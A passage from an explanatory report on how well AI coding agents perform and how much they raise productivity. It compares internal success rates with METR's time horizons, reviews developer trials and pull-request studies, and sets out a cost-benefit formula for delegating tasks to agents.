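Suppose a team delegates only run monitoring, at which agents succeed 79 percent of the time, and serving code, at which they succeed 25 percent of the time. If a third of the tasks are monitoring, the overall success rate is 43 percent. If two thirds are monitoring, the rate is 61 percent, although the agents are no better. Now suppose the agents improve by 10 points at both kinds of work, and the team responds by delegating more serving code, so that monitoring is again a third of the tasks. The overall rate still falls from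 61 to 53 percent.

OpenAI's data contain signs of both effects. From January to August, monitoring and technical help were the categories of agent use that grew most noticeably. Since agents are good at monitoring, its growth could have raised the average. But OpenAI found that researchers were also delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a human corrects for most of the increase in length, but a three-hour task in October may still have been harder than a three-hour task in March.

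The same shift is visible outside OpenAI's research teams. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Part of the rise may come from people using Codex more, since someone who makes more requests is more likely to make a long one. The figure also includes requests the agent failed to complete.

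The amount of delegated work also grew quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. More expensive models explain some of the increase, but the October figures probably include many jobs that nobody would have given to an agent in March.

Success rates also leave out the work people kept for themselves. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents did in August. If researchers mostly keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, agents would succeed less often on a random task from their to-do lists than on the tasks they delegated.

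Anthropic uses a measure that includes undelegated work. The Rundown AI reports that in August, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure shows how much work has moved to agents, but not how often they fail at the tasks they are given, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

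### Naam's ratios

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

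Naam takes Google's figure from the company's published material on its Gemini 4 Argon model, and his ratios imply an 80 percent horizon of about nine minutes. That is close to the figure for OpenAI, but the agreement means little unless the two companies select, time and grade tasks in similar ways. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and says that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

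The ratio for OpenAI can be reconstructed from Naam's other figures:

1. He estimates that the best model on 1 September had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, and says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.
2. The 33-fold ratio uses an estimate for the matching model instead of the best one. If the internal horizon is again 12 minutes, the matching model's horizon must be 33 × 12 minutes, or about 6.6 hours.
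3. The 6.6 hours is not a METR measurement. Naam inferred it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use human times. To turn an index score into hours, one has to assume that the relationship between the two measures in other models also holds for this one.

So 33 is the ratio of a converted index score to an estimate from delegated work. Both can be checked against other figures.

METR's formula gives a rough check on the 12 minutes. Treat the October rates as if they applied to tasks at the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, which are 2.83 and 5.66 hours long. The odds of unaided success are then 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54. Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds by 0.63, which means a slope β of 0.66, and the horizons are:

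h₅₀ = 2.83 × 0.85^(1/0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours

h₈₀ = 2.2 / 4^(1/0.66) ≈ 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes

This is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but the 80 percent figure lies far outside the two bands, so small changes in the measured rates would change it a lot. An October rate of 32 percent for the longer tasks, instead of 35, would give 28 minutes, and a rate of 38 percent would give between 6 and 7 minutes.

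GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon, about a 40-hour work week, can replace the converted index score in the ratio. If its 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long, it is about eight hours, or 30 times the 16-minute figure. Naam's ratio of 33 is therefore reasonable on these assumptions. At 50 percent, the ratio is about 18 (40 hours divided by 2.2 hours). This ratio is more reliable because the internal horizon of 2.2 hours falls within the range OpenAI measured.

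### Could the gap be an artefact?

Naam discusses the criticism that the index may be a poor substitute for METR's measure. The two don't always move together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. A conversion based on older models could therefore be wrong for new ones.

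This criticism applies strongly to the 133-fold ratio, because an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours would normally go with a 50 percent horizon of more than three work weeks, about three times what METR found for GPT-6 Astra. It applies only weakly to the 33-fold ratio, which hardly changes when METR's own result replaces the index.

Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best models can do. That might explain part of the 133-fold ratio, which uses the best model from any company, but the 33-fold ratio already accounts for it by matching the models.

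A third is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver or a bug fix in a file the agent can't open. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but nobody does this for ordinary requests. Even in SWE-Bench Pro, about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The table repeats the calculation for different shares of impossible tasks, assuming the same share in both bands and both months. It gives the 80 percent horizon on the remaining tasks.

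| Share of tasks that are impossible | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Eight hours as a multiple of October's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 29 |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 18 |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 11 |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 6 |

Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. In September, OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If it did the same in November, and many impossible tasks end with uncertain outcomes, impossible tasks may also be rarer in its figures than among researchers' requests.

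Naam also argues that the 80 percent horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict, so the gap is widening. The table's uncorrected figures support him, since the horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. But if a fifth of the tasks were impossible throughout, the horizon more than doubled. The uncorrected 50 percent horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's recent pace but faster than its long-run average.

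All of these figures understate how fast agents improved if researchers also gave them harder tasks of the same length over time, and overstate it if researchers instead got better at choosing tasks that agents can do. OpenAI's caveat covers both possibilities, and its published rates can't distinguish between them.

An hour of work may also mean something different in the two sets of estimates, because Kwa and colleagues timed people new to the code, whereas OpenAI's estimates may describe a researcher who already knows it and would finish sooner. METR's times could also be off by as much as a factor of 2.3, according to ErnestScribbler's calculation.

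Several moderate differences could together account for the gap. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, the internal 50 percent horizon would be about four hours instead of two, and the 18-fold gap would shrink to about 10-fold. If a newcomer would also need three times as long as OpenAI estimates, the gap would shrink to about threefold. Stricter grading could explain the rest, since METR's study of maintainers found that horizons fell by at least half when people rather than tests judged the code. Nobody has measured these effects on OpenAI's tasks, so the calculation shows only that METR's horizon and OpenAI's success rates could both be accurate.

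Naam would still be right on the practical question. A researcher at OpenAI who delegated a three-hour job in October had slightly less than an even chance of the agent finishing it without help. Even if impossible requests and strict reviewers explain the gap, people who delegate still have to deal with both. His evidence against METR's trend is weaker, because changes in what people delegate can hide or exaggerate progress.

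### What a fair comparison would need

A like-for-like comparison would start with a random sample of the jobs that researchers delegated, including those with unclear outcomes. For each job, the company would save the original request and a copy of the files at that time. People both familiar and unfamiliar with the project would then attempt the same jobs from the same starting point, which would show how much familiarity affects the time they need. If several competent people failed at a job, the company could class it as impossible and report it separately.

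The company would next run the agent several times on each saved job without help, using the same model and scaffold that METR had tested. Reviewers would grade the agent's work and people's work by the same standard, without knowing which was which. Fitting METR's curve to the agent's results would give a horizon that could fairly be compared with METR's. Running next year's model on the same jobs would measure its improvement separately from changes in what people delegate, as long as the jobs and their solutions stayed out of its training data.

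All this would be expensive, because people would have to repeat many hours of finished work. OpenAI could start more cheaply, without timing any new tasks, by applying its classifier and time estimates to METR's public tasks. If it rated METR's two-hour tasks at 40 minutes, for example, one hour in OpenAI's estimates would equal three of METR's, and the 18-fold gap at 50 percent would fall to sixfold.

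## Do higher success rates make programmers more productive?

Higher success rates probably make programmers more productive, but by much less than people might expect from the rates. A success rate leaves out the time people spend instructing an agent, waiting for it and reviewing its work. It is measured on a fixed set of tasks, but programmers with an agent may choose different ones, including some they would once have thought not worth doing. It also leaves out the work of combining the finished code with other people's changes and releasing it.

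Suppose a programmer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the rest on reviews, planning and meetings. If an agent cuts the coding time to 8 hours, including the time spent instructing it and checking its work, the same week's work takes 32 hours, so the programmer can get 25 percent more done. If coding took no time at all, the gain would be only 67 percent.

Some productivity studies measure the gain per task, meaning how much sooner someone finishes a particular job. Others measure the gain per developer, such as the extra code a person produces in a month, or per product, meaning the extra software that reaches users. A large gain per task can lead to only a small gain per product.

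### The trial in which AI slowed people down

Early trials found large gains per task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers built a simple web server as quickly as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, were about 56 percent faster. But few programmers spend much of their time writing basic web servers, and the model had probably seen many examples of them in training.

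METR tried the same comparison on real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed on that issue. Because the developers listed the issues before the coin flip, its result could not affect which issues they chose.

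The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their total time, including time spent on changes after another contributor reviewed the code.

The developers took 19 percent longer to complete issues when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Outside experts had predicted larger savings than the developers did, with economists predicting 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

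Screen recordings suggest where the time went. When developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4 percent waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, so much of their reviewing went to code they didn't use.

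Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that they needed little help. The AI was unreliable, performed poorly on large projects, and lacked information that contributors had never written down. Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation, because developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount.

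In METR's August 2025 test, which took most of its issues from one of the projects in the trial, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38 percent of its runs. An agent can therefore complete a substantial share of a project's issues even though similar models slow down the people who know the project best. But the trial covered only 16 people on mature projects, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying its result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

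### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. The intervals ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, but the trial probably missed much of AI's benefit.

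The main reason is that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

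Holding back tasks can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour each on seven of them and nine hours each on the other three, for an overall saving of 34 percent. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10 percent.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took. Developers often worked on another task while an agent worked on the first, and some found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

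In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people to estimate their own gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Value can rise less than speed because people use some of the extra speed on less important work. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At about that time, the developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI, though they also thought it was helping. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

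A later experiment avoided the problem of developers refusing to work without AI by giving it to everyone. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

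In the pilot, nobody could hold back a difficult task, and counting only active human time reduced the problem of waiting for agents. But the pilot compared one model with another, so it can't show how much either speeds people up compared with working without AI. It also used a single task with an easily measured goal, the kind of work agents do best.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

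Trials of single tasks don't show whether people get more done over a month. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company trials in which randomly selected developers received a tool that suggested code. Among the 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26 percent more tasks than those without. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6 to 46 percent.

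*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm's switch to agents, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and grew further with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

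The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, in early 2026. It may have come from something other than AI, or from AI use such as automatic reviewers or tools missing from the firm's logs. He and colleagues therefore place AI's total effect between roughly 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at only 14 to 18 percent, and neither result was significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

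The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that the gain did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pull requests to reach the public target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers therefore seem to have produced more code, though these checks don't show that it was equally valuable.

The share of pull requests that developers later *reverted*, or undid, did not rise. This suggests that sudden failures did not become more common, but a reversion count misses bugs that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. People also checked less, a change that the gain in merged pull requests does not show. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while automated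 reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

AI use raised output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022, but the 12 percent increase in older ones was not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI was least helpful to people working on mature projects they knew well.

Studies disagree about who benefits most. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports the opposite. In that study of about 160,000 developers on GitHub, less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones gained more. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers.

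### More code, but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked whether the extra code reached users. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI tool use, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. Developers from the same period would have made a less reliable comparison, because many of them may have been using AI privately.

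The table shows how much weekly output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, and a *release* is a version packaged for users.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions (2022) | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents that people supervise as they work (2025) | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
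| Agents that work alone (2025) | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | Not estimated |

Adding up the columns gives the study's main results, which are increases of about 180 percent in commits, 50 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases. The study did not observe these full gains in any one group of developers, because the figures for code suggestions come from people who adopted them in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025. The figures also average each developer's percentage change, so people who write little code count as much as those who write a lot. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. Total output therefore probably rose less than the averages suggest.

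People may also adopt a tool just as they become busier, which would make it look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two tools that don't use AI. Commits showed no lasting increase after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro. They rose by 23 percent after developers adopted Docker, which packages software to run on different machines. Being busier could therefore account for some of the 109 percent increase in commits, but not most of it. These two tools also had much smaller effects than the AI tools on the other measures.

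Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, their estimates imply that the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

[θA^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly this stage's output depends on the previous stage. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent, because people would still have to review the code and decide what to release. That limit can rise if developers spend some of the time they save on coding doing those jobs, or if agents take over part of the reviewing.

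More software doesn't necessarily mean more use, either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 across four marketplaces combined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

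### Do better benchmark scores predict more useful agents?

The best evidence that higher success rates make programmers more productive comes from following the same users as models improve. Demirer and colleagues tracked people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits declined and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were its leading models, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. Early users of Copilot's code suggestions, whose model did not change over the period studied, showed no such rise. Better models are therefore a more likely cause of the increase than users' growing skill with the tool. METR's pilot with Fable 5 provides similar evidence for a single task.

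He and colleagues found no similar effect at their company. Developers who used AI gained no more than colleagues who didn't after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, although METR's time horizon rose more than fourfold from the first of these models to the last. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. The comparison would also miss any benefit that reached the whole company at once. Demirer and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing developers with those from a year earlier, but their estimates may include the effects of other changes during the year.

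Benchmarks are less reliable for predicting which of two models will be more useful. Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra in Hong's test of real work, although their benchmark results were similar. Maintainers also reject code that passes its tests, and rates of unaided success inside OpenAI are low, which shows that a model can score high and still leave people a lot of work.

The case for large gains is strongest at AI companies, whose staff use agents heavily. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. He accounts for coding being only part of the job, but assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.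 The GitHub data are a reason for caution, since they show that supervised agents raised lines of code more than eightfold but releases by only a fifth.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at what Anthropic produces instead of how much code it writes. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

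If METR is right, AI has done much more than increase the amount of code written, and the human stages of the work have not cancelled out the benefit. But METR measured the improvement mostly on tasks with clear answers, so its result is good evidence that agents help researchers build models with higher benchmark scores, and much weaker evidence that those models are more useful to programmers who use them.

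## When does it pay to delegate a task that an agent completes half the time?

Delegating a task with a 50 percent chance of success saves time if the result is quick to check and mistakes do little harm. Even if every failure means starting from scratch, the agent is worth trying when instructing it and checking its work take less than half as long as the job. If checking is slow, or a few harmful mistakes go unnoticed, delegating can be worse than doing the job without the agent.

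### The calculation

The decision depends on seven quantities, with times and losses measured in hours of the person's work:

- *H* is the time to do the job oneself.
- *s* is the time to specify it for the agent.
- *v* is the time to check the result.
- *p* is the agent's success rate on jobs of this kind.
- *d* is the share of failures that checking catches.
- *R* is the time to repair or redo a failure that checking catches.
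- *L* is the loss from a failure that slips through.

Delegating takes less time on average when:

s + v + (1 − p)(dR + (1 − d)L) < H

The person always spends s and v. If the agent fails, the person also spends R on a failure they catch or loses L on one they miss. When checking catches every failure and each one has to be redone from scratch, d is 1 and R equals H, so the condition becomes:

p > (s + v) / H

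An agent that succeeds one time in four is still worth using if instructing it and checking its work take less than a quarter of the time it would take to do the job by hand.

The table applies the formula to three jobs that would each take a person four hours. The agent succeeds half the time. A person takes 15 minutes to specify each job and the full four hours to redo it if the agent fails.

| Job | Time to check | Failures caught | Loss from a missed failure | Average total |
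|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 45 minutes | All | None missed | 3 hours |
| Slow check | 2 hours | All | None missed | 4.25 hours |
| Leaky check | 45 minutes | Four in five | 20 hours | 4.6 hours |

Only the quick-check job is worth delegating. With the agent, it takes three hours on average, one if the agent succeeds and five if it fails, so someone with four hours until a deadline might still prefer to do it alone.

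When checking misses one failure in five, the job takes a total of 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20) = 4.6 hours. Only one job in ten ends in a missed failure, but that is enough to eliminate the time saved by delegating. The job would break even if a missed failure took up 14 hours instead of 20, or if checking caught seven failures in eight.

Even a check that misses some failures is much better than none, since the average total without it would be 10.25 hours. In general, checking saves time on average if v is less than (1 − p) × d × (L − R), which is 6.4 hours here. If a missed failure loses no more time than a caught one, as with a rough chart that someone can redraw, there is no reason to check.

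People make mistakes too, and H should include the time lost to them. Suppose a person doing the leaky-check job has a one-in-twenty chance of making a mistake that wastes 20 hours. Doing the job then takes five hours on average, and so does redoing it. Delegating now also takes a total of five hours on average, the same as doing the job yourself.

### Money, attention and waiting

The formula can include running costs if they are converted into hours. If a person's time is worth $100 an hour, a $3 run adds about two minutes and a $48 run adds about half an hour. On CursorBench, Gemini 4 Neon at medium effort costs roughly $3 per task on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting costs roughly $48. The $48 setting would use up about half of the hour saved on the quick-check job, unless it also succeeded more often. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*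 that charts of growing time horizons leave out what the work costs.

The formula measures attention rather than elapsed time. If the agent needs two hours to run, the quick-check job takes an average of three hours of attention, but the result arrives after an average of five hours. That's a good trade only for someone who has other work to do in the meantime.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tries to measure attention from 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. A ten-minute period counted as working time if the person typed at least one message, and it counted only once however many agents were running. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Dividing that estimate by the person's working time gave savings of between 1.5-fold and 13-fold, depending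 on the person. The person with the largest saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, and the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5.

METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds because the model usually gave longer estimates than people did, and the records include only jobs that people chose to delegate. The method may also miss some time spent checking, because half an hour of reading code without typing adds nothing to the total.

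Some of the jobs would not have been worth doing by hand. In a sample of eight pull requests by one staff member, three and a half were work that person would otherwise have skipped, and they accounted for about 47 percent of the estimated time. For such jobs, the time spent on delegation should be compared with the value of the result. If V is that value in hours, and the person drops the job when the agent fails, delegating is worthwhile when s + v is less than pV. With the quick check, a four-hour job is worth delegating if its result is worth more than two hours. If the result is worth three hours, the average gain is half an hour, although a measure based on time saved would count four hours for each success.

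### How long does checking take, and what does it miss?

Most evidence on the effort of checking compares AI-written code with human-written code, so it doesn't measure what share of the job checking takes. In the company that doubled its pull requests, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge than others of the same size by the same author. They received about 9 percent more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), however, reports that reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-written code. Neither figure measures reviewers' attention, since a pull request can spend most of its time waiting.

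Extra AI output can also create work for people who didn't ask for it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which an AI tool drafted a fix for each reviewer comment. Reviewers who saw the drafts spent 5.5 percent longer looking at the code, because they felt responsible for checking the drafts too. The increase disappeared when the tool showed the drafts only to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers.

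*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on what checking misses. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions with *assertions* written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that says what must be true of a result, and raises an error if it isn't. One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. A plausible assertion for this function was wrong because it rejected the correct result if a shared item appeared twice in the first list.

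The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation.

People also misjudged 26 percent of correct assertions, and the formula leaves out the time spent redoing good work that checkers reject. If they reject and redo a share *f* of successes, delegating takes p × f × R longer. At 26 percent, that would add about half an hour to the quick-check job.

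Whole coding jobs are probably easier to check than single assertions, because a person can run the program and many failures are obvious. A submission may also contain several faults. If it has three, and a reviewer has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each, the chance of noticing at least one is 87.5 percent. That is exactly the break-even rate for the leaky-check job, though the reviewer may still miss the other faults.

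But people often don't check that carefully. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Nearly all had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 78.5 percent said this had happened more than once or twice. The more often respondents accepted code because it looked right, the more often they reported such bugs. In METR's 2025 trial (Becker et al.), by contrast, 75 percent of the experienced maintainers said they read every line. That may have helped them avoid bugs, but it also took time.

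An AI reviewer can catch some of what people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 percent of the bugs within its first five comments, up from 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Results were much worse on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs made sense only to someone who knew the rest of the project. They were also worse on large changes that touched many kinds of file.

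If a person catches half of all failures and an AI reviewer independently catches 72 percent, together they catch 86 percent. But they may tend to miss the same failures, and an AI review can change what the person looks at. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 participants found a median of 50 percent of planted problems, whether or not they first saw a review by GPT-4. That review named 42 percent of the problems on average, and people who saw it mostly looked at the lines it mentioned. Reading the code before the AI's comments might keep people from focusing on those lines.

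### How long is it worth checking?

The leaky-check job assumes that the person stops after 45 minutes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, treat checking time as a choice. In their mathematical model, longer checking catches more mistakes, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. One formula they use is:

d = 1 − e^(−αv)

α (alpha) measures how good the person is at checking. Someone who catches 80 percent of failures in 45 minutes has an α of about 2.1 per hour. On the leaky-check job, this person does best by checking for about 80 minutes, which catches 94 percent of failures. Delegating then takes 4.04 hours in total, slightly more than the four hours the job would take by hand. Someone who catches 82 percent in 45 minutes can get the total down to 3.96 hours and should delegate.

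Huang and colleagues show that such sudden switches are a general feature of their model. Two people with nearly the same skill can rationally make opposite choices, and a small improvement in the agent can move someone from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

Delegating a task can be the best choice for an employee but a bad one for the company if the employee does not bear the full consequences of a mistake. Suppose that a company loses 20 hours to a missed failure, but only five of those fall on the employee responsible. With an α of 2.1, the employee does best to delegate the job and check it for two minutes. The employee then loses under three hours on average, while the company loses almost ten. An employer that counts only finished jobs may therefore encourage delegation that it should avoid.

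### Repairing a failure or trying again

Failed work is often partly useful. If half of the slow-check job's failures need one hour of repair and half need a complete redo, R averages 2.5 hours, the total falls from 4.25 to 3.5, and delegating saves time. METR's estimates of repair time for rejected code were well under an hour. But R can exceed H. One developer told Becker and colleagues that he had wasted at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before he discarded the changes and solved it himself. A time limit on repairs helps avoid this.

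The person can also run the agent again after a failure. If they have to check each attempt, a retry is worthwhile when its chance of success is greater than v / R, or about 19 percent for the quick-check job. An agent with a 50 percent chance on every job is well above that threshold. With METR's mix of reliable, hopeless and uncertain tasks, a second attempt after a failure succeeds only 17 percent of the time, so the person should usually take over after one failure.

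A reliable automatic test changes this, because the person doesn't have to look at attempts that fail it. Suppose four copies of an agent try the quick-check job in parallel, and the person reviews one attempt that passes, if any do. The average total is 1.2 hours for the agent with a 50 percent chance on every job and 2.15 hours for the agent with METR's mix. With one attempt and the same test, the total would be about 2.6 hours for both.

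Real tests sometimes accept wrong code, and more attempts give wrong code more chances to pass. Datacurve found a rate of 8.5 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. If each wrong attempt had that chance of passing, ten attempts at a job the agent can't do would produce at least one false pass 59 percent of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) accounts for the harm from false passes when it calculates the value of repeated attempts. Agents solve the easy tasks within a few tries, and a pass on the remaining hard ones is more likely to be false. False passes came mostly from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests may be worth more than extra attempts.

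### OpenAI's version of the calculation

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, made a similar calculation with measured times. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, such as preparing reports, spreadsheets and slides. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks in its public set and 109 minutes to review a model's result. A model took only a few minutes. In the "try once, then fix it" calculation, the expert reviews the model's work and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task:

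average time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task

Here w is the model's win rate, the share of tasks on which experts judged its work better than a professional's. This is the delegation formula with d equal to 1, R equal to H, and zero time spent writing instructions.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
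| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

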